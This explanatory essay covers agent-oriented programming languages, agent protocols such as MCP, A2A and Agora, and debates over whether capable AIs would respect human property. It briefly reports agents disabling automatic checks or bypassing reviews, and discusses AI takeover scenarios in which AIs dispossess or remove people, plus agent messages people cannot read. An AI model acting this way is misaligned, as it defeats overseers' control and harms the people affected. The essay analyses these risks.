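If agents can learn unfamiliar languages, someone could design one for them. In June 2026, on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Samaruga (2026) asked why agents still write in languages designed for people to edit. Samaruga proposed an "agent application language" that agents would write and people could inspect. Software would convert the code into a form that web browsers can run, such as WebAssembly.

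One argument for such a language is that agents can easily do tedious work. The language could require every part of a program to declare exactly what data it accepts and returns. Many programmers would find this tiresome, but an agent could write the declarations with little effort, and the compiler could use them to catch more mistakes. Bun gained a similar benefit when it moved to Rust.

Shorter programs could also save money, because AI companies usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. Suppose a program takes 30% fewer tokens in a new language than in Python, but the agent must first read a 20,000-token guide to the language. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the guide costs as much as writing 4,000 tokens, so the new language saves money only on jobs that would take more than about 13,300 tokens of Python. Large projects would easily exceed that,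 but fixing extra mistakes in the unfamiliar language could use up the savings.

Chaals Nevile, replying to Samaruga, objected that models need many examples, which languages designed for people already have. Sharma and colleagues' work weakens this objection for the strongest agents, which managed with a short guide and trial runs. Designers could also have agents write thousands of programs in the new language, test them and use the ones that pass as training examples. But an AI company would have to train on those examples, and it has little reason to do so for a language with no users.

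A new language's lack of libraries is probably a bigger obstacle than its lack of example code. A Python program can import NumPy in one line, while a program in a new language has to do without it, rebuild it or call the Python version through an adapter. Rebuilding takes less work than it used to, but someone would still have to test and maintain the new library. Calling the Python version is easier, and it keeps Python in use.

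Nevile also objected that people must be able to check the code they rely on, because models are untrustworthy. Melvin Carvalho largely agreed and described agents that had turned off automatic checks or bypassed reviews to get their changes accepted. An agent could translate its code into Python for a human reviewer, but the reviewer would have to trust the translation. Nevile suggested that programming might shift towards languages that are easy to inspect, even if they take more work to write. Such a language would suit agents writing code for people to read, so it would still be a standard built around human needs.

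Neither side of this exchange offered measurements. A useful test would give the same agent the same jobs in Python and in the new language, then compare the errors, the total cost and the time people needed to review the code. Even if the new language did clearly better, it would at first matter mainly for new software, since existing programs would still have to be translated and checked. For now, the easiest way to get many of the benefits is probably to have agents use the strictest settings of languages that people already know.

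## The protocols AI agents use with one another

An AI agent can write a program for its own use in any language it can handle, but another agent can read its messages only if the two share a format. Agents that have never met must start with a format both already know, and so far that has nearly always been a standard designed by people. In some experiments, agents have made up their own formats for the content of their messages, but the systems that carried the messages stayed the same.

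### The layers of one request

Suppose a traveller's agent asks a hotel's agent for a room using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. The request depends on several layers of standards, listed here from the network upwards.

| Layer | What it does for the room request | Who designed it |
|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Delivers the data from one company's computers to the other's | Researchers funded by ARPA, from 1973 |
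| TLS | Encrypts the data and confirms that it is going to the hotel | Internet engineers in the 1990s |
| HTTP | Sends the request to a web address and reports success or failure | The web's designers, around 1990 |
| JSON-RPC | Names the operation and numbers the request, so that the agent can match the reply to it | Programmers in the 2000s |
| A2A | Records whether the task is under way, waiting for an answer or finished | Google, 2025 |
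| Content | "A double room for two nights from 12 March" | The agents, usually in English |
| Meaning | Whether the guest leaves on 14 March | Mostly left to the agents |

People designed the first five layers. JSON-RPC is based on JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, such as "nights": 2. Programmers chose JSON partly because they could read it.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most specify delivery and format in detail but do much less to ensure that both sides mean the same thing. A2A does better than most because it lets the hotel's agent pause a task and ask for missing information, but this helps only if the agent notices that the request is unclear. If both agents are confident about the departure date but have different dates in mind, the protocol will deliver their messages without revealing the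 mismatch.

### MCP and A2A

The hotel's agent now has to look for a free room in the booking database. For this it can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. With a few fields left out, its request might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_rooms

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_rooms",
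            "arguments": {"arrival": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2}}}
```

The first three lines are HTTP, and the part in braces is JSON-RPC. MCP adds rules about which operations exist and how to describe a tool. The hotel chose only the name of the tool and the arguments it accepts.

The 2025 A2A specification also makes reusing existing standards a guiding principle, and lists HTTP, JSON-RPC and Server-Sent Events, a web standard for sending a stream of updates. The traveller's agent learns what the hotel's agent can do and how to log in by reading the hotel agent's "agent card", a JSON file on the hotel's website.

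MCP's developers have made the protocol more like the rest of the web to suit equipment that companies already had. In earlier versions, an agent and a tool began with a handshake and then kept a session open, so later requests had to reach the same server or one that shared its records. This was awkward for large services, which spread requests over many servers. In July 2026 the developers announced on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that they had removed both. Each request now carries all the information the server needs about the sender. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* explains that any server can therefore answer any request, as with other HTTP services.

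The Agentic AI Foundation now looks after both MCP and A2A. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the Agentic AI Foundation's backers. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it about a year later. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A that August, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later.

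MCP is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software libraries are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same library again each time they build a program. A more informative figure comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. One of its directors wrote on MCP's blog that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries.

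The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that A2A's supporters grew from about 50 organisations to over 150 in a year. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so deployments are better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat is one of the first large apps to take part, so a user can ask Celia to start a WeChat call. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support A2A on their cloud platforms.

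### How agents write a protocol in Agora

Neither protocol specifies what the two agents write inside a message. English can express almost any request, but a language model has to read and write every message, which costs money. A fixed format is cheap to use, but someone has to design it and write the code. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called Agora, in which the agents design the formats and write the code themselves, but only for requests they make often.

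In their first example, a tour company's agent regularly asks a weather service's agent for forecasts.

1. The tour agent asks in English for the weather in London on a certain date. The weather agent's language model reads the question, looks up the forecast and replies in English.
2. After several such exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already has a suitable protocol. It finds none and proposes one.
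3. They agree that a request will contain a location and a date. The reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "snowy". They save these rules in a plain-text protocol document.
4. Each agent writes a short program to handle its own side.
5. From then on the two programs exchange the data and neither agent calls its language model. If a program fails, the agents go back to English.

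Each request includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the protocol document. An agent that doesn't recognise the hash can download the document, check that its hash matches and write its own program. Nobody has to keep a central list of protocols.

The weather protocol is new, but the agents built it from English words, metric units and JSON, and they send its messages over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. The fingerprint also comes from an old standard, SHA-1. It is a poor one, because researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

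### When a negotiated protocol pays

In the weather example, an exchange in English cost 2 cents on average, while negotiating the protocol and writing both programs cost 4.3 cents. So the protocol saves money from the third exchange on. Over 1,000 exchanges, the agents would spend 4.3 cents instead of $20, ignoring the tiny cost of running the programs.

If an engineer charged $200 to design the same protocol and write the code, it would take 10,000 exchanges to recover the money. Agents can therefore afford protocols for pairs of businesses that would never have hired an engineer to connect them. If all language model prices fell by 90%, the agents' protocol would still pay for itself on the third use.

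Marro and colleagues then tested Agora with 100 agents running on three language models. Of these, 85 were assistants and 15 were services, such as hotels, taxis and restaurants. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three English exchanges of the same kind with a service, and negotiated a new one after five. A service could also ask to negotiate once it had handled ten English requests from any of the assistants. The agents published their protocol documents in shared databases.

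The network handled 1,000 requests for $7.67. The same requests cost $36.23, nearly five times as much, when the agents used only English. The dollar amounts below follow from the shares Marro and colleagues give.

| Activity in the Agora network | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in English | 54% | $4.14 |
| Checking whether an existing protocol would do | 22% | $1.69 |
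| Writing the programs | 17% | $1.30 |
| Negotiating new protocols | 6% | $0.46 |

Agents spent most of the remaining money communicating in English, which they used for rare requests and for the first few exchanges before a protocol existed. The gap would have widened if the test had continued, because agents pay for a protocol only once. Searching for existing protocols cost over three times as much as negotiating new ones, so a good shared catalogue might save more than better negotiators would.

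The test was a simulation in which the taxi service, for example, did not send real taxis. The researchers also decided which agents could contact one another and when they should negotiate. Some assistants made far more requests than others. This is realistic, but it also favours protocols, because a busy pair of agents recovers the cost sooner.

Using Agora was five times cheaper than having agents discuss everything in English, but a format designed by engineers would have been just as cheap to run. Compared with such a format, Agora saves the engineers' work. It therefore lowers the rewriting cost in the switching condition, and some of the coordination cost when only two parties need to agree.

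### The Agent Network Protocol and what companies use

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), developed by an open-source community, includes a similar scheme. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites Agora and describes much the same steps. One agent explains in natural language what it needs and suggests protocols. The other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-offer. Once they agree, each writes its own code.

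ANP adds a joint test, in which the agents agree on test data and check that their two programs work together before using the new protocol. This can catch mismatches that Agora leaves until a program fails. For example, if one agent sends dates as day, month, year and the other expects month, day, year, a test with 25 March would fail at once, but 3 April would be read as 4 March and pass.

ANP also lets agents prove their identity, and it requires a person's approval for risky actions such as transferring money. Chang and colleagues criticise the existing internet because its web pages are designed for people, so agents have to imitate clicking and browsing to use them. They want to replace those pages but keep the infrastructure underneath. ANP runs on ordinary web servers and HTTPS, which makes it easier to adopt.

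Evidence that companies rely on negotiated protocols is hard to find. In February, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) found in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that most agent protocols were still only concepts. They counted MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP among the few already coming into use, but the developers of Agora and ANP have published no evidence of use comparable to MCP's download figures or Huawei's deployment of A2A. In August, *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) went further, describing deployed groups of agents as communicating only in natural language. That is too strong, since A2A messages can also carry structured data, but it is consistent with negotiated protocols being little used.

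One likely reason is that MCP already provides much of what Agora offers. A tool on MCP publishes the exact fields it accepts, so an agent can send structured data the first time without negotiating. Security is another likely reason. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents. A hash proves that nobody has altered a protocol document, but not that the document is safe to follow. A company also may not want its agent to write and run new code at the suggestion of a stranger's agent.

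### Messages that people cannot read

In February 2025 a video spread widely online of two AI agents on a telephone call, one of them booking a hotel for a wedding. When they discovered that they were both AI, they stopped speaking English and exchanged rapid electronic tones. Two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon and told the agents to switch to sound signals if they recognised each other as AI. The tones came from ggwave, an existing program by Georgi Gerganov that turns text into sound, and anyone with the same program could turn them back into English. Many viewers mistakenly thought the agents had invented a secret language.

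Language models can also exchange KV caches, which are much harder for people to read. Before a model answers a prompt, it reads the whole text and calculates several lists of numbers for each token in each layer of its network. The KV cache stores these numbers, and the model uses them while it writes. If a coding agent passes a long conversation to a testing agent that uses a different model, the second model normally has to read the whole conversation again. It could save time by using the first model's cache.

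*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the University of Chicago and Microsoft, tested sharing caches between models in eight pairs. On one graphics processor, loading a finished cache for 40,000 tokens took 0.08 seconds, compared with 4 seconds to read the text. But simply giving one model another's cache made its answers much worse. On questions that require facts from several documents, most pairs lost more than half their accuracy.

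The loss of quality came mainly from about 11% of the layers, on average. DroidSpeak recalculates those layers and reuses the rest. The second model could then start its answer about 3.1 times sooner, and the whole system handled up to four times as many requests, with almost no loss of quality. Engineers have to identify the sensitive layers for each pair of models in advance. The two models must also have the same architecture, and in the tests both were variants of the same original model.

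Later researchers have tried to connect models that differ more. In *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained software to convert caches between small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Models given a converted cache answered an average of 57.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, about 95% of their score when they read the text themselves. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a method that also works when the receiving model has never seen the original text. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs little more than a weighted average of two models' caches, but both models must have read the same prompt and have caches of the same shape.

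These translators work in one direction between two particular models, so ten different models would need 90 of them. If every model could convert its cache to and from one common format, 20 would be enough. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method of that kind, and it did much worse than direct translation. From Llama to Gemma, for example, its accuracy was 14%, compared with 43% for their own translator. Models can already use English as a common format because they all read it.

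Caches are also much larger than the text they represent. The Llama model in Liu's timing example stores 65,536 numbers per token, at two bytes each, so its cache for 40,000 tokens takes up about 5.2 gigabytes, compared with about 160 kilobytes for the text. Sending the cache over a connection of one gigabit a second would take 42 seconds, ten times as long as the second model needs to process the text. Exchanging caches therefore makes most sense inside a data centre, where connections are much faster.

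Companies may have other reasons to keep using text with outsiders. A cache contains traces of everything the model has read, which may include a customer's file or the owner's confidential instructions. A2A's designers built it to let agents work together without revealing their internal state. Text also leaves a record that both companies can check if they disagree about what their agents promised.

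Even if a company's own agents sent each other caches instead of English, only the content of the messages would change, and they would still travel over networks that people designed.

### How groups of agents settle on a convention

Two agents can negotiate a protocol, but a large group needs a way to settle on the same one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied a simple version of this problem in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. Agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each remembered only its own last few rounds, and none knew that it belonged to a larger group.

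Groups of 24 agents usually settled on one name within about 15 rounds, and larger groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Sometimes certain names won more often than chance would predict, even when a single agent with no memories showed no preference between them. A few chance successes made an agent slightly more likely to repeat one name, its partners copied it, and small differences in how the agents learned grew into a strong preference across the group.

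The result resembles Arthur's lock-in, because an agent that changes alone loses points when everyone else uses the same name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. In the most easily swayed groups, these agents overturned the convention when they made up about 2% of the group, while in the most resistant groups they had to make up about 67%. The threshold depended on the language model and on which name the group had already chosen. In a similar 2018 experiment with people, on which Baronchelli also worked, the threshold was about 25%.

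The range is too wide for the experiment to show how stable a real protocol would be. The names were also equally useful, and no software depended on them. An agent that remembers only a few games forgets the old name almost as soon as it stops hearing it, but a company that has built its booking system around a protocol can't abandon it that quickly.

### Whether agents would create their own lock-in

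In Agora's 100-agent network, similar protocols sometimes arose independently in different parts of the network because not all the agents could see the same databases. The agents could still communicate because the sender picked one of the available protocols and the receiver could learn it. As with adapters in Arthur's model, choosing the same protocol matters less when agents can use a second one with little effort.

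It also makes a bad protocol easier to leave. If two agents find a format that saves a tenth of a cent per exchange, and switching costs another 4.3 cents, they recover the cost after 43 exchanges. A weather service with 10,000 customers would find it harder to abandon the old format, but it could keep the old program running for customers that had not yet switched.

Changing the public standards for agents already creates extra work. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, dropped a label that identified the contents of messages in earlier versions. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that this affects every program that reads such messages. An example agent card from the Agentic AI Foundation offers three ways to connect, each in both the old version and the new one, much like running IPv4 and IPv6 side by side.

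Unlike the owners of IPv4 networks, MCP's users have so far upgraded quickly. Cloud companies and toolmakers began to support the July version within days. A few widely used libraries handle most of the details, so their maintainers can do much of the work for everyone else. MCP's developers nevertheless promise to keep outdated features working for at least twelve months, to give people time to plan. If agents maintained most of the software that uses MCP, that period could probably be shorter.

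Lock-in among agents could become stronger if they start exchanging caches. Suppose a company runs nine agents on variants of one model, and they use DroidSpeak to share the caches of long documents. A tenth agent from a competing model family would have to read every document from the beginning, so it would need to be noticeably better to be worth adding. This would be another case of increasing returns to adoption. Translators like Lee's would weaken the effect, but an outsider can build one only with access to both models' caches, and companies that sell closed models have little reason to provide it.

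## Property law as a standard AIs might keep

Property law resembles a technical standard in some ways. It settles who owns what, so a bank can lend against a house without first negotiating what ownership means. Nobody gains by abandoning it alone, which is also true of the naming conventions that groups of AI agents settled on in experiments. Several writers have argued that very capable AIs would therefore keep human property law and leave human owners in peace, because replacing it would endanger the AIs' own holdings. If they are right, the risk of switching to another system could protect people even from AIs that no longer need their work.

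The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Most of the experts at a workshop he had attended thought it very important for future robots to have the right values, but Hanson thought good law mattered more. People choosing a country to retire in look for friends, low prices and protection from theft, and pay little attention to surveys of the inhabitants' values. He argued that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be much like these retirees, with few skills to sell but able to live comfortably on what they own if the robots respect property.

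Hanson attached the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. His post does not explain why they would.

### Assadi's argument

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi gives a reason why AIs might keep property law. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own things such as land and shares. His argument has five steps.

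1. A complex economy needs secure property, because people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing.
2. Taking everything from one group makes other owners fear that they will be next.
3. AIs that owned property would have the same fear, provided there were many of them and none could take control alone.
4. They would therefore leave human property alone, even if people no longer did any useful work.
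5. All this holds only if changing to another arrangement would cost the AIs more than they would gain.

His main evidence for the first step is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot have caused all of the collapse.

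For the second step, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would stop trusting property rights. He calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. It can work even if owners do not like one another or trade with one another.

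Even a small risk of later losing its own property could deter an AI from seizing human property. Suppose an AI owns $9 million of shares and would receive another $1 million if AIs divided up all human property. If the seizure also left it with a 2% chance each year of losing everything, its $10 million would be worth only about $7 million at 5% interest, so it would be better off leaving people alone. A yearly risk of a little over 0.5% would cancel the gain. If people owned so little that the AI's share was only $100,000, a risk of about 0.05% would be enough. People would therefore become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrank, as long as robbing them created some fear among AIs. Without that fear, even a tiny theft would be profitable.

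### Trade with people

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but their argument relies on AIs profiting from trade with people. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If they trade, each gets 3 and can trade again. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more from trade than it would have from a successful attack.

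Salib and Goldstein leave out interest and write that including it would in general only mean more rounds, but sometimes no number of rounds would be enough. At an interest rate of 0.1% a round, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth only about 3,000 today, which is less than the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent. For peace to be the better choice, trade would have to be large or grow quickly, as well as last a long time.

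People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything. They compare an AI to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because doing the job itself would use up computing time. But if it was short of energy, which people need too, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that once people have nothing to offer, legal rights for AIs will no longer make people safer.

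Assadi's argument is meant to hold despite that point, because the people it describes can live entirely off their property. It requires less of people and more of the legal system than Salib and Goldstein's argument does.

### The alternatives Assadi considers

AIs could replace the present system with property rights for a single superintelligence, for AIs that coordinate better than any human, or for AIs in general. Assadi argues that none of these is likely to be worth the cost of switching.

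A single AI that could do everything itself would have no other AIs to frighten and no need for the existing economy. Assadi told Filan that property rights would not help much in this case, but that it probably won't happen. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research and r is 1.5, each doubling of total effort takes about 30% less time than the one before, and progress explodes. If r is instead 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer, and progress fizzles out.

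Assadi thinks r may well have been above 1 in recent years, but that this depended on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not keep pace with a sudden explosion. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%. He says estimates of r are extremely noisy, so his figure is mostly a personal judgement.

Without an explosion, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because they are much better at some tasks than at others. His examples of what they could not yet do, such as booking a flight, quickly became outdated. But the argument depends only on AIs relying on human firms and courts long enough to build up property of their own.

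Property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so AIs that coordinated perfectly would not need them. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have reasons to hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping a promise. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

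Assadi does not think better coordination alone would lead AIs to rob people. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not steal his stock. Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the island's people and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any local authority to negotiate with or shared legal system, whereas AIs and people would start out under the same law.

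Assadi points out that most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war, and he sees no special reason for AIs to unite against people when alliances of AIs and people are just as possible. Denying AIs all rights, including property rights, could give them a reason, as slavery gave slaves a reason to revolt.

### Could AIs agree to leave people out?

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, answers arguments of this kind without naming Assadi. It treats a single dominant AI as quite plausible, but also discusses a world of many AIs that respect one another's property. Two such AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people.

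Assadi's second step fails if AIs see no connection between robbing people and robbing one another. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you would not conclude that he was a thief. The AI with $9 million in the example would then face no extra risk and would gain $1 million.

If Anyone Builds It adds that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can. They would then not need to judge a partner's honesty by how it had treated people. People could not do the same, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trick. The page compares human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. A revolution will eventually remove the mice from power, though nobody can predict when.

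There may also be fewer separate AIs than Assadi expects. People specialise and trade partly because they cannot easily transfer skills. A person has to train for years to become a surgeon, whereas an AI could copy a surgeon AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. AIs that can copy, share and merge their weights might have little need to specialise, and could end up closer to one mind than to a market of separate owners worried about their property.

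One of Filan's several related objections to Assadi was that AIs could distinguish between those that still do useful work and those that don't. Assadi replied that most AIs will expect to end up among those that don't, because newer models will make them obsolete too, and that they will want to keep what they earned. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, makes a similar comparison with pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support the old, because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. But unlike AIs supporting human pensioners, American taxpayers expect to join the group they support.

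Some AIs might be too advanced to fear obsolescence, but Assadi thinks they would still have to worry about weaker AIs going on strike. Filan objected that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small models. If they do, that is a reason to keep small models running, but not to let them own anything.

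Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a trade to an ant. Filan objected that pigs presumably don't want to die, yet people kill them without worrying that AIs might one day follow the example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe a rule against killing either. He also said that most people have never thought about AIs judging them, but every AI will know that more advanced ones are coming.

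He was more dismissive of merging, for which he saw no obvious use. He took simulation more seriously, since an AI could run a possible business partner through a thousand situations to see whether it would cheat. But he thought AIs might be able to simulate people as well, and so include them in such deals. On inspecting minds, Assadi's essay points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. This defence is fragile, because better tools for reading neural networks would help people supervise AIs but would also help AIs trust one another without using human property as a test.

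Filan also raised the problem that one AI might seize human property against its own interests, which would give the others less reason to hold back. If each AI had, say, a 0.5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of 200 would do it would be 63%, assuming they act independently. Assadi found the problem somewhat concerning but hoped that AIs would police one another. He put the overall risk of a disaster such as human extinction at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

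### Amending the law instead of replacing it

Replacing all of property law would be very difficult, but excluding one group from it could be much easier. A legislature can cancel one group's rights without touching contracts, company law or the land register, just as a network can block one computer without changing its protocol. The change would take only a short statute, and AIs would have almost nothing to relearn. The main drawback would be that the remaining owners might trust the law less.

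Assadi recognizes this, since his Alaska example is an amendment of this kind. But the historical cases suggest that fear spreads mainly to people who resemble the victims or do business with them. The Bolsheviks' seizures threatened nearly every owner in Russia. When the United States expelled the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, it kept protecting white settlers' farms. Assadi argues that the policy hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its promises, but those tribes had good reason to think they were next.

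Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Portugal's trade suffered, but the Inquisition continued. AIs that lent money to people would likewise risk losing it if the borrowers' property were seized, so people who owed money to AIs might be somewhat safer than people who owned everything outright.

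The abolition of slavery, which Assadi mentioned to Filan, ended the ownership of people but not of land or shares. A legal system can therefore stop recognising a whole category of property and keep the rest. Assadi's proposal would likewise end the ownership of AIs, and he evidently expects other property to remain secure. Owners can accept such a change if they see a reason for it that does not apply to what they still own. AIs might find a similar reason, however unjust, to exclude people from property rights.

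AI agents might not even have to exclude anyone openly. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects them to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as follow them. They could write lenient rules for themselves, or set standards too demanding for people to meet. If the resulting fines and fees exceeded what human owners' property earned by 2% of its value each year, the owners would lose half of it in about 34 years, even though every title deed would still be valid.

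People could try to prevent this by keeping control of governments. A reader's comment on Patel's post objects that groups have rarely, if ever, kept their political power after losing all their economic power. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without votes usually keep their property, and that few governments tax them ruinously. But governments hold back because they benefit from trading with these groups, and idle human owners would not have that protection.

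### Keeping the law without the people

AIs could keep property law unchanged without needing living people. A standard lasts because its current users depend on one another, so it can outlast the people who made it. Railways kept Stephenson's gauge after he died, and banks kept their COBOL programs after the programmers retired. Under property law, when someone dies without a will or heirs, their property generally goes to the state, and that rule would also work for the last human owner.

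The argument from infrastructure to human survival therefore needs the further premise that AIs would lose more by getting rid of people than they would gain from the property, land and energy that people use. The usefulness of human-built law does not establish this, because AIs could keep the law whether or not they got rid of people. The loss would have to come from something about the people themselves, or from how other AIs would react to their removal.

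| Why AIs might lose by getting rid of people | When the reason would fail |
|---|---|
| People do work that would otherwise use up scarce chips | AIs run short of something people also need, such as energy |
| Other AIs would fear that they were next | AIs regard people as a special case, or one AI is in control |
| People could destroy valuable equipment in a war | AIs can win quickly and with little damage |
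| AIs care about people | Their values change as newer models replace older ones |

Of these reasons, only the fear of being next depends on AIs and people sharing a system of property. The others could protect people even under laws that AIs had written from scratch. The fear of being next is also the hardest to test in advance, because it depends on what AIs would infer from an event that has never happened.
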